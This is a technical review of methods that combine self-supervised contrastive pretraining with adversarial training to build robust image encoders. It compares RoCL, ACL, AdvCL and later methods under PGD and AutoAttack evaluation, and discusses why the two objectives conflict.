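# Combining self-supervised pretraining with adversarial robustness training

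## Self-supervised learning, adversarial training and the tests for a robust encoder

Self-supervised pretraining trains a neural network on images without human labels. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small changes to an image that an attacker has chosen to make the network fail. Researchers combine the two to get a robust encoder. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a feature vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later tasks use. It is robust if an attacker who slightly alters the pixels cannot change those numbers enough to matter. Anyone with such an encoder could then build a robust system by putting a simple classifier on top and training that classifier in the ordinary way on a modest labelled set.

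The main reason for wanting this is that adversarial training needs considerably more data than ordinary training, and labels cost money. *ProFeAT* (Addepalli, Dey and Babu, 2024) gives the same reason for leaving labels out of adversarial training. Some methods use a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one together in adversarial training. They work, but *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that their robustness drops sharply when only 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 are available. (CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes; CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes.) This raises the more ambitious question of whether unlabelled images alone are enough.

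### Learning features without labels

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which much of the work on robust encoders builds on. SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies, called views, of each image in a batch of N. The alterations, called augmentations, are a random crop resized to full size, a random colour distortion and a blur. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of two different images form a negative pair.

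Each of the 2N views passes through the encoder, by default a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network), which outputs 2,048 numbers per view. A second, much smaller network called the projection head reduces these to 128. The loss compares the resulting vectors by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them), and it falls when a view resembles its partner more than it resembles the other 2(N − 1) views in the batch. At Chen and colleagues' largest batch size, 8,192 images, each positive pair has 16,382 negatives. Training that pulls positives together and pushes negatives apart is called contrastive learning.

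Pushing negative pairs apart prevents collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same vector. If the loss only rewarded agreement between positive pairs, a collapsed encoder would score perfectly despite being useless. Some self-supervised methods avoid collapse without negative pairs.

What the encoder learns depends heavily on the augmentations. In SimCLR, no single augmentation was enough to learn good representations, even though the network could match the positive pairs almost perfectly. Crops from one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the network can pair them by colour and ignore what is in the picture. Distorting the colours prevents this. When they raised the distortion from one eighth of its default strength to full strength, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network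 trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%, so contrastive learning benefits from stronger augmentation than supervised learning does.

The projection head will matter a good deal for robust encoders. After training, SimCLR discards the head and keeps the 2,048 numbers that went into it. Those features gave accuracies more than ten points higher than the head's own output. Chen and colleagues suggest that, because the loss trains the head's output to ignore augmentations, the head can discard anything an augmentation changes, while the layer before it can keep that information. They tested this by adding random rotations to pretraining and then training small networks to predict which of four rotations an image had undergone. The networks were right 67.6% of the time using the encoder's features and 25.6% using the head's output, where chance gives 25%.

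A linear classifier trained on SimCLR features from a ResNet-50 reached 69.3% accuracy on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 four times as wide, accuracy rose to 76.5%, about the same as a standard ResNet-50 trained with labels. All of these accuracies were measured on images without adversarial perturbations.

### Adversarial examples and how to train on them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a small budget, to make the network fail. The budget, written ε, is usually the largest change allowed to any single pixel. The standard ε for CIFAR images is 8 on the common pixel scale of 0 to 255, or 8/255 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is about 3% of the range from black to white. An attacker can raise or lower each pixel by up to that amount, independently of the others.

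Attacks, like training, use the gradient of the loss. They compute how the loss changes with the pixels instead of the network's weights, then move the pixels to increase it. The version that needs the least computation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step of size ε. Even that one step can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a network read 99.2% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST set correctly, but only 6.4% after an FGSM attack with a generous ε of 0.3.

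The stronger attack in their paper, projected gradient descent or PGD, has been the workhorse of the field since. It picks a random starting point within the budget around the clean image x. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by a small fixed step α in that direction. If a pixel has now strayed more than ε from its original value, the attack puts it back on the edge of the budget. Then it repeats:

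xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) )

Here L is the loss, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and Π is the step that brings pixels back within the allowed range. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. Seven such steps can move a pixel by up to 14 levels, so the attack can reach the edge of the budget and keep searching along it.

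Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. The objective is a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, an attacker looks for the change δ that most increases the loss on a given image, while the trainer's outer minimization seeks weights that keep the average loss low even under these worst-case changes. In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current network on each batch, then takes an ordinary training step on the resulting images.

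Neither the inner maximization nor the outer minimization can be solved exactly, and the paper defends the method largely with experiments. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that PGD does about as well as any gradient-based attack can. For the outer step they rely on Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. They concede that the theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold for their networks, but the loss still fell steadily in training.

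Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Its clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified images) was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. Training from scratch seems to require the multi-step attack. Networks that they trained on FGSM examples at large budgets withstood FGSM but had no resistance to PGD. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports the same near-zero robustness to PGD for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on FGSM examples at a budget of 8.

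TRADES, the other standard form of adversarial training, starts from that loss of clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduces the method and splits a classifier's errors under attack into two parts: images it gets wrong even without an attack, and images it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed change carries them across. A toy example shows that reducing one kind of error can increase the other. The data are points on a line whose true class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on clean points, but an attacker can flip every one of them. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no attack can increase its errors.

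TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

L( f(x), y ) + β · max over x′ within ε of x of L( f(x), f(x′) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second, the smoothness loss, measures how much the network's output on the clean image differs from its output on the worst nearby image. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this term as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The weight β (1/λ in the notation of the original paper) sets the balance between the two terms. The effect with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was as follows.

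| Weight β | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

The smoothness loss does not use the label y, so half of a successful supervised method works unchanged on unlabelled data. The TRADES paper mentions this only briefly, as a convenience for people who have some extra unlabelled images. If the loss compares feature vectors instead of class predictions, it also works for an encoder with no classifier. Training a robust encoder this way still requires a replacement for the first term in TRADES, which keeps the features informative.

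TRADES starts its attack on the smoothness loss from the clean image plus a little random noise. An attack that started from the clean image alone would never move, because the two outputs are identical there, so their difference is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

### Measuring robustness

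Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack and perturbation budget. It is an upper limit on the network's accuracy against the strongest possible attack within that budget, because a better attack may cause the network to misclassify more images.

PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20) was the usual test for some years, but it can badly overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace this to PGD's fixed step size, which is rarely the right one, and to the cross-entropy loss it normally maximizes. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the network grows more confident. When the network gives the correct class a probability very near 1, the gradient with respect to the pixels becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero,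 and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the network's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). Nearly all of its gradient entries were zero and PGD was ineffective, but the attack began to work once they divided the scores by a constant.

This is gradient masking, apparent robustness that exists because weak gradient attacks fail and that stronger attacks remove. The adversarial examples are still there.

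Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far. One of these climbs the cross-entropy loss. The other climbs a loss that, for a correctly classified image, is

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the network's three highest scores in order. Multiplying every score by a constant leaves this ratio as it was, so the trick with large scores no longer hides anything. (AutoAttack uses a variant of it that aims at specific wrong classes.) The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

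Across 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the difference was more than ten points. One model with 93.52% clean accuracy had 89.48% robust accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0% under the full AutoAttack set. Accuracy fell less for standard adversarial training. The Mądry model went from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and TRADES from 56.43% to 53.08%. The public leaderboard RobustBench has since adopted AutoAttack, and by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) it covered more than 120 defence models.

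Accuracy is normally a few points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, but a large gap suggests gradient masking, which label-free methods have been prone to. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Addepalli and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained with supervised TRADES scored 49.35% under PGD-20 and 47.60% under AutoAttack. RoCL, one of the first methods to combine contrastive learning with adversarial training, scored 39.54% and 23.38%. Claims about robust self-supervised learning that rest on PGD-20 alone therefore deserve some suspicion.

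All of these attacks need a classifier, so the evaluation has to add one to the encoder first. There are two common ways to do this. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains a single linear layer on its features, normally on clean images, and the attack then runs against the encoder and layer together. Adversarial full fine-tuning continues adversarial training on the whole network, including the encoder, using labels.

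Linear probing is the more direct test of the pretraining. The linear layer is trained without adversarial examples, so any robustness in the combined system must come from the encoder. Full fine-tuning updates the encoder with adversarial training, which is itself known to produce robustness, and Addepalli and colleagues object that the outcome then depends on the number of epochs, the learning rate and the weight on the smoothness loss. Their own results support the objection, since the two tests lead to quite different conclusions about the same encoders. They pretrained one network with their label-free method and one with supervised TRADES, both on CIFAR-100, and transferred both to STL-10, another image set. Under linear probing, the label-free encoder had much higher robust accuracy, 19.46% against 11.26%. After 25 epochs of adversarial full fine-tuning, the two were nearly equal,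 at 31.23% and 31.01%. (The linear-probing figures come from AutoAttack and the fine-tuning figures from GAMA, a faster attack that gives similar numbers.) Fine-tuning also produced a gap in clean accuracy that was absent under linear probing, 68.77% against 64.22%.

Full fine-tuning tests something different, but it may well be the better choice for a practitioner with labels and computing time. A good starting point also speeds it up.

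The linear probe itself can also affect how robust an encoder appears. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) found that retraining only the last layers of an adversarially trained network can preserve its robustness, which makes probing meaningful. But *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) found that some features of such a network are more robust than others, and that a classifier using the wrong combination gains some clean accuracy but loses more robustness. Addepalli and colleagues saw a mild form of this on CIFAR-100 when they replaced the linear layer on their encoder with a two-layer network. Clean accuracy rose from 61.05% to 63.81%, and robust accuracy fell from 27.41% to 26.10%.

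### Robustness sits in the encoder

Choosing a better classifier does not seem to make up for a fragile encoder at all. Addepalli and colleagues found this in two experiments on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10, a network that is larger than the ResNet-18 and common in robustness research.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | GAMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
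| Same encoder, frozen, with an adversarially trained linear layer | 80.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TRADES adversarial training | 60.22 | 28.67 | 26.36 |
| Same network after ordinary full fine-tuning | 76.11 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

In the first experiment, they froze an ordinary encoder and trained only the linear layer on adversarial examples. Robust accuracy stayed at exactly zero. A linear layer can only reweight the features it receives, so if a small change to the pixels greatly alters all the useful features, no weighting will make the predictions robust. The ordinary network seems to have been trained with labels, since its accuracy of 80.86% matches that of the supervised network elsewhere in the paper, while the SimCLR network there reached 70.85%. The experiment therefore does not quite show that training a robust linear layer would also fail with a self-supervised encoder. It would be surprising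 if it succeeded, though, because the SimCLR network also had a robust accuracy of 0%.

The second experiment did the reverse, fine-tuning all of a robust network on clean images in the ordinary way. Clean accuracy rose by 16 points, but robust accuracy under GAMA fell from 26.36% to 0.11%. Ordinary fine-tuning has no loss term that protects robustness, so the network returns to the fragile features that best serve clean accuracy.

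Results on other datasets are consistent with this. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) started from a robust pretrained model and compared several ways of adapting it to Caltech256, a set of object photographs, with ordinary training. Linear probing, which leaves the encoder unchanged, kept far more robustness than the other methods at similar clean accuracy. For non-robust encoders, by contrast, *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) found that fine-tuning the whole network reduced robustness less than fine-tuning part of it. It also found that networks built on ordinary ImageNet pretraining were more sensitive to attack than networks trained directly on the target task.

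## Training on both objectives at once

Adversarial training needs a loss that the attacker can raise and the trainer can lower. In supervised training, that loss depends on labels. The simplest way to train a robust encoder without labels is for both the attacker and the trainer to use the contrastive loss, which doesn't require labels. In this approach, called joint training, the network learns useful features and robust ones in a single stage. The best-known methods of 2020 and 2021, RoCL, ACL and AdvCL, all do this by adding an attack to SimCLR.

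### An attack that needs no labels

SimCLR's loss is a form of InfoNCE. For a view a, with its partner b and N negatives, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / ( exp(s(a, b)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(a, nᵢ)/τ) ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity between two outputs of the projection head, nᵢ is the i-th negative and τ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction works like the probability of picking b as the partner of a from N + 1 views. A lower temperature makes the fraction more sensitive to small differences in similarity.

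Suppose the temperature is 0.5, the partner has a similarity of 0.9, and there are two negatives with similarities of 0.1 and 0.0. The three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1.00, so the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. An attacker, who doesn't need to know what the photographs show, then changes the pixels of a so that its similarity to the partner drops to 0.3 and its similarity to the first negative rises to 0.6. The exponentials become 1.82, 3.32 and 1.00, the fraction falls to 0.30 and the loss rises to about 1.22, so the network now matches a to the wrong photograph.

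*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) proposed a PGD attack that uses the contrastive loss in place of cross-entropy, and built RoCL around it. For each image x, RoCL makes two augmented views, t(x) and t′(x). It then searches for the change to t(x), within the perturbation budget, that most increases the loss against t′(x) and the other images in the batch. RoCL uses the perturbed image as a third positive view.

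RoCL then updates the network to minimize the sum of two terms. The first compares the clean view t(x) with two positives, t′(x) and the adversarial view, and adds the exponentials of the two similarities in the numerator. The second, weighted by a constant λ, compares the adversarial view with t′(x) alone.

The second term matters because, in the first, a close match with the clean partner can make up for a poor match with the adversarial view. In the example above, adding an adversarial view with a similarity of 0 to the numerator lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.27. The second term has no clean match to compensate, so the network has to bring the adversarial view close to t′(x).

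The loss used to generate the training attacks matters a good deal. When Kim and colleagues lowered cosine similarity instead of raising the contrastive loss, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.27% to 9.30%. Mean squared error did nearly as well as the contrastive loss under PGD (40.12%) and better on clean accuracy (88.35% versus 83.71%).

### Separate statistics for clean and adversarial images

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced ACL in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, published the same year as RoCL. They observe that a network is fragile partly because small changes in the pixels produce large changes in its features. Contrastive learning already trains features to stay the same under crops and colour changes, so they also train them to stay the same under adversarial changes.

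They tried three versions. One attacks both views of each image and contrasts the two adversarial views. Another attacks only one view and contrasts it with the clean one. The version that worked best, and that later papers mean by ACL, has a clean branch and an adversarial branch. Training goes as follows:

1. Make two augmented views of every image in the batch.
2. Run five steps of PGD to find two changes at once, one for each view, that together raise the contrastive loss between the views.
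3. Compute the contrastive loss on the clean pair in the clean branch, and on the adversarial pair in the adversarial branch.
4. Add the two losses with equal weight and update the network.

The attack perturbs every image in the batch, so the negatives in the adversarial branch are adversarial too. This makes the task considerably harder than RoCL's, which pairs an adversarial view with a clean one.

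The two branches share all their weights except those for batch normalization. A batch normalization layer subtracts each feature's mean over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. During training it also keeps running averages of the means and deviations to use at test time. Clean and adversarial images can produce very different means and deviations, so if both pass through the same layer, the running averages fit neither kind. Earlier work on supervised training found that mixing the two kinds lowers both clean and robust accuracy, and Jiang and colleagues saw the same harm in contrastive training. ACL therefore uses dual batch normalization, which keeps two copies of every batch normalization layer, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. The finished encoder uses the adversarial copy.

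Accuracy and robustness depend surprisingly heavily on which copy of the normalization layers one keeps. Fang, He and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with dual batch normalization in *3SAT*, a method descended from ACL, and tested each path with a linear probe on CIFAR-10. The clean path had 85.68% clean accuracy and 15.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the adversarial path had 72.37% and 38.42%. The convolutional weights were identical, so the normalization layers alone account for the 23-point difference in robustness.

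Fang and colleagues see this as a reason not to have two paths, because a user has to choose between good features and robust ones. Their method, 3SAT, uses a single set of layers and did better than either path on both measures, with 89.14% clean accuracy and 49.73% under AutoAttack. This seems to contradict the 2020 finding, but the difference may come from which images each method attacks. ACL attacks heavily augmented views, while 3SAT attacks the original photographs, so the statistics may differ less in 3SAT. Fang and colleagues also point out that vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, have no batch normalization layers to duplicate.

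### More views and borrowed labels

A year later, Fan, Liu and colleagues introduced AdvCL in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021). They made two criticisms of the earlier methods. First, RoCL and ACL attack crops with distorted colours, whereas a real attacker changes whole, ordinary images. Second, contrastive training teaches a network to tell every image from every other, which is a different task from telling classes apart, so robustness on the first task may not carry over to the second.

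To address the first complaint, AdvCL attacks the original image x. It contrasts four views of x: two augmented views, the adversarial version, and a version that keeps only the high frequencies. To make this last view, AdvCL applies a Fourier transform, which breaks the image down into patterns from coarse to fine. It then sets every coefficient within a distance of 8 from the centre of the spectrum to zero and transforms back. This removes broad areas of colour and shading but keeps edges and fine texture. Fan and colleagues chose this view because attackers tend to concentrate their changes in the high frequencies, which also help ordinary networks to generalize. PGD looks for the change to x that most increases the contrastive loss over the views, and the network minimizes the same loss.

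To address the second complaint, AdvCL adds a classification task with pseudo-labels. A SimCLR encoder already pretrained on ImageNet turns each training image into a feature vector, and k-means clustering sorts the vectors into K groups. Each image's group number serves as its pseudo-label. AdvCL repeats the clustering for five values of K (2, 10, 50, 100 and 500) and gives each set of labels its own linear classifier. It then runs supervised adversarial training on these labels alongside the contrastive task, using a separate attack that raises the cross-entropy loss on the pseudo-labels.

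Most of the gain seems to come from attacking the original image. Fan and colleagues measured 42.48% accuracy under PGD-20 and 73.12% clean accuracy when they attacked both augmented views, as in ACL's adversarial branch. Adding the clean views raised these to 43.51% and 74.22%. Attacking the original image instead of the augmented views raised them to 50.19% and 80.17%. The high-frequency view, which the paper emphasizes, added only 0.26 and 0.68 points. Removing pseudo-labels from the full method lowered its scores from 50.45% and 80.85% to 48.89% and 77.73%.

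The pseudo-labels may make the comparison unfair, because the ImageNet encoder has seen far more images than CIFAR-10 contains. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, replaced it with an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10. AdvCL's accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 42.57% to 37.46%, about level with ACL in their tests, and its clean accuracy dropped from 80.85% to 73.23%. Fan and colleagues had made much the same replacement, with ten clusters, and lost almost nothing, with clean accuracy still at 80.34%. The choice of attack doesn't affect clean accuracy, so the two groups must have trained the method differently to get results seven points apart. It is therefore unclear how much AdvCL's performance depends on ImageNet.

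### Results with a frozen encoder

The table gives the results of linear probing on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255, as Addepalli and colleagues compiled them.

| Pretraining | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised TRADES | 83.74 | 49.35 | 47.60 |
| RoCL | 79.90 | 39.54 | 23.38 |
| ACL | 77.88 | 42.87 | 39.13 |
| AdvCL | 80.85 | 50.45 | 42.57 |

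RoCL, ACL and AdvCL all fall short of supervised training under AutoAttack, though AdvCL comes within about five points. The order is the same on CIFAR-100, with 8.66% for RoCL, 16.33% for ACL, 19.78% for AdvCL and 23.14% for supervised training with TRADES.

Much of RoCL's apparent robustness was illusory, as its 16-point drop between PGD-20 and AutoAttack shows. The tests in the RoCL paper could not easily have revealed this. Accuracy was 40.27% under PGD-20 and barely fell, to 39.74%, with 100 steps. The paper also tested RoCL on adversarial images made against other networks. Lower accuracy on such images than under a direct attack is a common sign of gradient masking, but RoCL correctly classified 66.76% of the images made against a Mądry-style network. The paper concluded from these results that RoCL was about as robust as supervised adversarial training. Training the linear layer on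 adversarial examples as well raised accuracy under PGD-20 to 47.69%, nearly equal to the 48.01% the paper measured for TRADES.

It is uncertain exactly how much accuracy RoCL loses. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning* by Zhang and colleagues reports an accuracy of 23.38%, but Fan and colleagues report 28.38% alongside the same clean and PGD-20 accuracies, so one of the two is probably a misprint. Luo and colleagues measured 26.12% in their own test. RoCL loses at least 11 points by any of these figures.

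AdvCL has a milder form of the same problem. It beats TRADES by one point under PGD-20 but trails it by five under AutoAttack. Fan and colleagues reported AutoAttack for their main results but tested the separate ingredients only with PGD-20. The full method scores eight points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, so a difference of a point or less between two of its variants means very little. The gain of nearly seven points from attacking the original image is more likely to be real.

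The choice of supervised baseline also affects how large the gap looks. Fan and colleagues found that AdvCL, the label-free method, scored slightly higher than a Mądry-style network, but that network reached only 42.22% under AutoAttack. Luo and colleagues tuned the same kind of network better and got 46.23%.

Joint training compares better with supervised training when the encoder is transferred to a new dataset. Fan and colleagues took encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear layer for STL-10. Under AutoAttack, AdvCL scored 25.74%, ACL 25.29% and the supervised encoder 22.26%, while RoCL was again last at 18.65%. The supervised encoder may lose its lead on new datasets because supervised training fits the features to the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

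### Results after adversarial full fine-tuning

Fan and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, again with a ResNet-18, change once the whole network gets further adversarial training with labels.

| Pretraining | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (Mądry-style) | 79.86 | 49.89 | 46.19 |
| RoCL | 81.01 | 51.35 | 47.88 |
| ACL | 82.19 | 52.82 | 49.27 |
| AdvCL | 83.62 | 52.77 | 49.77 |

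Under linear probing, the three label-free methods' AutoAttack scores differed by up to 19 points. Here they are within two points of each other and all above the supervised baseline, and RoCL's score has doubled.

Most of this robustness comes from the fine-tuning itself. Jiang and colleagues got 49.36% under PGD when they applied TRADES to a network with random weights, and 52.82% when they started from ACL's weights. Pretraining therefore added about three and a half points. That is a useful gain in this field, but a test in which every method gets about 49% from fine-tuning alone will make all the methods look good and hard to tell apart.

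A method can score poorly with a linear probe and still compare well after full fine-tuning. An earlier method, which pretrained models on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles and predicting rotations, scored 16.07% under AutoAttack with a linear probe, well below RoCL. After full fine-tuning it scored 48.13%, slightly above RoCL.

Luo and colleagues tested an intermediate setup, in which they kept the encoder frozen but trained the linear layer on adversarial examples. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.12% to 29.69% for RoCL and from 37.62% to 40.91% for ACL. Full fine-tuning raised it to 45.02% for RoCL and 49.46% for ACL. Training the linear layer this way accounts for three or four points of the gain, and the rest comes from changing the encoder.

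Joint pretraining is far more valuable when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues used labels for only 1% of CIFAR-10, about 500 images. They pretrained with ACL on all the images, trained a classifier on the labelled ones, used it to guess labels for the rest, and then ran adversarial training on everything. This achieved 75.66% clean accuracy and 50.67% under PGD, compared with 41.88% and 30.46% for UAT++, the leading method at the time for mixing labelled and unlabelled images. Luo and colleagues later measured ACL at 45.65% under AutoAttack in this setting, so gradient masking does not explain the advantage over UAT++.

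### What later methods changed

Researchers modified ACL more often than RoCL or AdvCL. Luo and colleagues' DynACL keeps both of ACL's branches and gradually weakens the augmentations during training, which raised linear-probe accuracy under AutoAttack to 45.04%.

Since 2025, researchers have changed the attack in several ways. PGD uses the same step size and number of steps for every image throughout training, although the network keeps changing and some images are easier to attack than others. *ASTrA* (Chhipa, Vashishtha and colleagues, 2025) replaces these fixed settings with an attack strategy that is learned during training and adapts to each image. By 2026 researchers were also using clusters to guide the perturbations, after a first round of ordinary SimCLR training. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) changes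 the views, using many crops of each image, and trains for far fewer epochs.

3SAT departs furthest from the original. Besides dropping dual batch normalization, it replaces SimCLR with BYOL, a self-supervised method without negative pairs that trains the encoder to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. It also makes one adversarial image per photograph instead of ACL's two. The adversarial loss pulls the features of that image towards those of the unaltered photograph. Because the two images are so alike, an encoder can minimize this loss by collapsing, so Fang and colleagues raise its weight steadily from zero during training.

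With a linear probe, 3SAT is about two points above the TRADES network in the first table under AutoAttack, and more than five points above it in clean accuracy. Fang and colleagues report that 25 epochs of adversarial full fine-tuning bring 3SAT to 93.55% clean accuracy and 66.79% under AutoAttack, compared with 55.54% for the best supervised ResNet-18 result they cite. The AutoAttack gain from fine-tuning is hard to explain. In their own comparison, every other label-free method finishes between 45% and 51% after fine-tuning, whatever its starting point. Their ablations vary only the pretraining, so they don't establish why the same kind of fine-tuning adds 17 points to 3SAT but only about 12 to ACL, which had more room to improve.

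## Why the two objectives conflict

Researchers have offered four explanations for why joint training falls short of supervised adversarial training. Contrastive learning may push apart images that belong together, build robustness for the wrong task, need settings that harm adversarial training, or rely on fine detail that a robust network has to ignore. All four could be true, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

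### False negatives

Without labels, a contrastive loss treats every other image in the batch as a negative. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so about one negative in ten is a false negative, meaning it is from the same class as the image. The loss pushes these pairs apart, although a classifier must later give them the same label.

*Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) argues that false negatives make an encoder vulnerable to adversarial attack even in ordinary training. SimCLR compares only the directions of feature vectors, so each image can be pictured as a point on a sphere. If every image repels every other, including those of its own class, the points spread out evenly. Each class then covers a wide area that touches its neighbours, and many images lie close to a boundary. Training with labels can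 instead gather each class into a tight cluster with a wide gap around it.

On CIFAR-10, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.19 times the average distance within a class for self-supervised contrastive learning, and 1.98 times for supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels to treat all images of a class as positives for one another. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of only 1/255, the self-supervised encoder had 13.7% accuracy and the supervised one had 24.3%.

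The argument is weak where it infers robustness from wide gaps between clusters, a step the paper calls intuitive. Such gaps protect an image only if small changes in its pixels produce small changes in its features. The supervised encoder had the wider gaps but still scored zero under attack at the standard perturbation budget of 8/255.

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The table gives the share of clean ImageNet accuracy that ResNet-50 encoders lost under attack in each paper. SimCLR and MoCoV3 use negative pairs, while BYOL, DINO and SwAV do not, though SwAV sorts images into clusters of equal size, which also spreads them evenly.

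| Encoder | Gupta and colleagues, PGD at 0.25/255 (%) | Çağatan and colleagues, average over attacks (%) | Çağatan and colleagues, FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63 | 55 | 49 |
| SimCLR | 84 | 53 | 65 |
| SwAV | 84 | 57 | 67 |
| BYOL | 56 | 48 | 47 |
| MoCoV3 | – | 46 | 43 |
| DINO | – | 55 | 67 |

MoCoV3 fits the false-negative account least well, because it uses negatives but was the most robust encoder on average. Gupta and colleagues had found MoCoV3 much more fragile than DINO and took this as support for their view, but they tested both as vision transformers. Çağatan and colleagues also found MoCoV3 more fragile with large transformers, where it lost 51% and DINO lost 42%, but they found it more robust than DINO with a ResNet-50. The difference between the two therefore seems to depend more on architecture than on negatives. The first two versions of MoCo also use negatives,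 but the first lost 71% and the second 52%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to a better projection head, although the public models they compared differ in other ways too. They also measured distances between and within classes on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful correlation with robustness.

The two papers disagree less than it appears from the averages, which include universal perturbations, where an attacker applies one fixed change to every image. The supervised encoder did poorly on these. Under FGSM, which tailors the change to each image, SimCLR again lost more accuracy than the supervised encoder. With linear probing on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the supervised encoder lost the least of all eight encoders. SimCLR, the basis of RoCL, ACL and AdvCL, is probably more fragile than the supervised encoder, though contrastive encoders are not always more fragile.

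Removing false negatives gives a more direct test. Gupta and colleagues dropped a negative from the loss whenever its features were too similar to those of the image it was compared with. They lowered the similarity threshold from 0.99 to 0.7 during training, as the features became more reliable. This raised SimCLR's accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing about half of the gap to the supervised encoder. The same change helped less in adversarial training at 8/255, where it raised RoCL from 40.8% to 43.1% and ACL from 39.8% to 41.3%. Their RoCL baseline is far above the 23% to 28% that other groups report, so their setup must differ.

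### Attacked images that resemble other images

Adversarial training adds a related problem, which *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (Yu, Lou and colleagues, 2022) calls identity confusion. Suppose an attack alters a photograph of a cat until its features lie close to those of a truck in the same batch. The loss pulls the clean image of the cat towards its attacked copy, and therefore towards the truck. It also pushes the clean image away from the truck, which is a negative, so the two forces partly cancel.

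Attacks probably also make the problem of false negatives worse. The easiest way to raise the contrastive loss for an image of a cat is often to move it towards a negative it already resembles, which is likely to be another cat. The loss then pushes the two cats apart especially hard, because InfoNCE gives the most weight to the most similar negatives.

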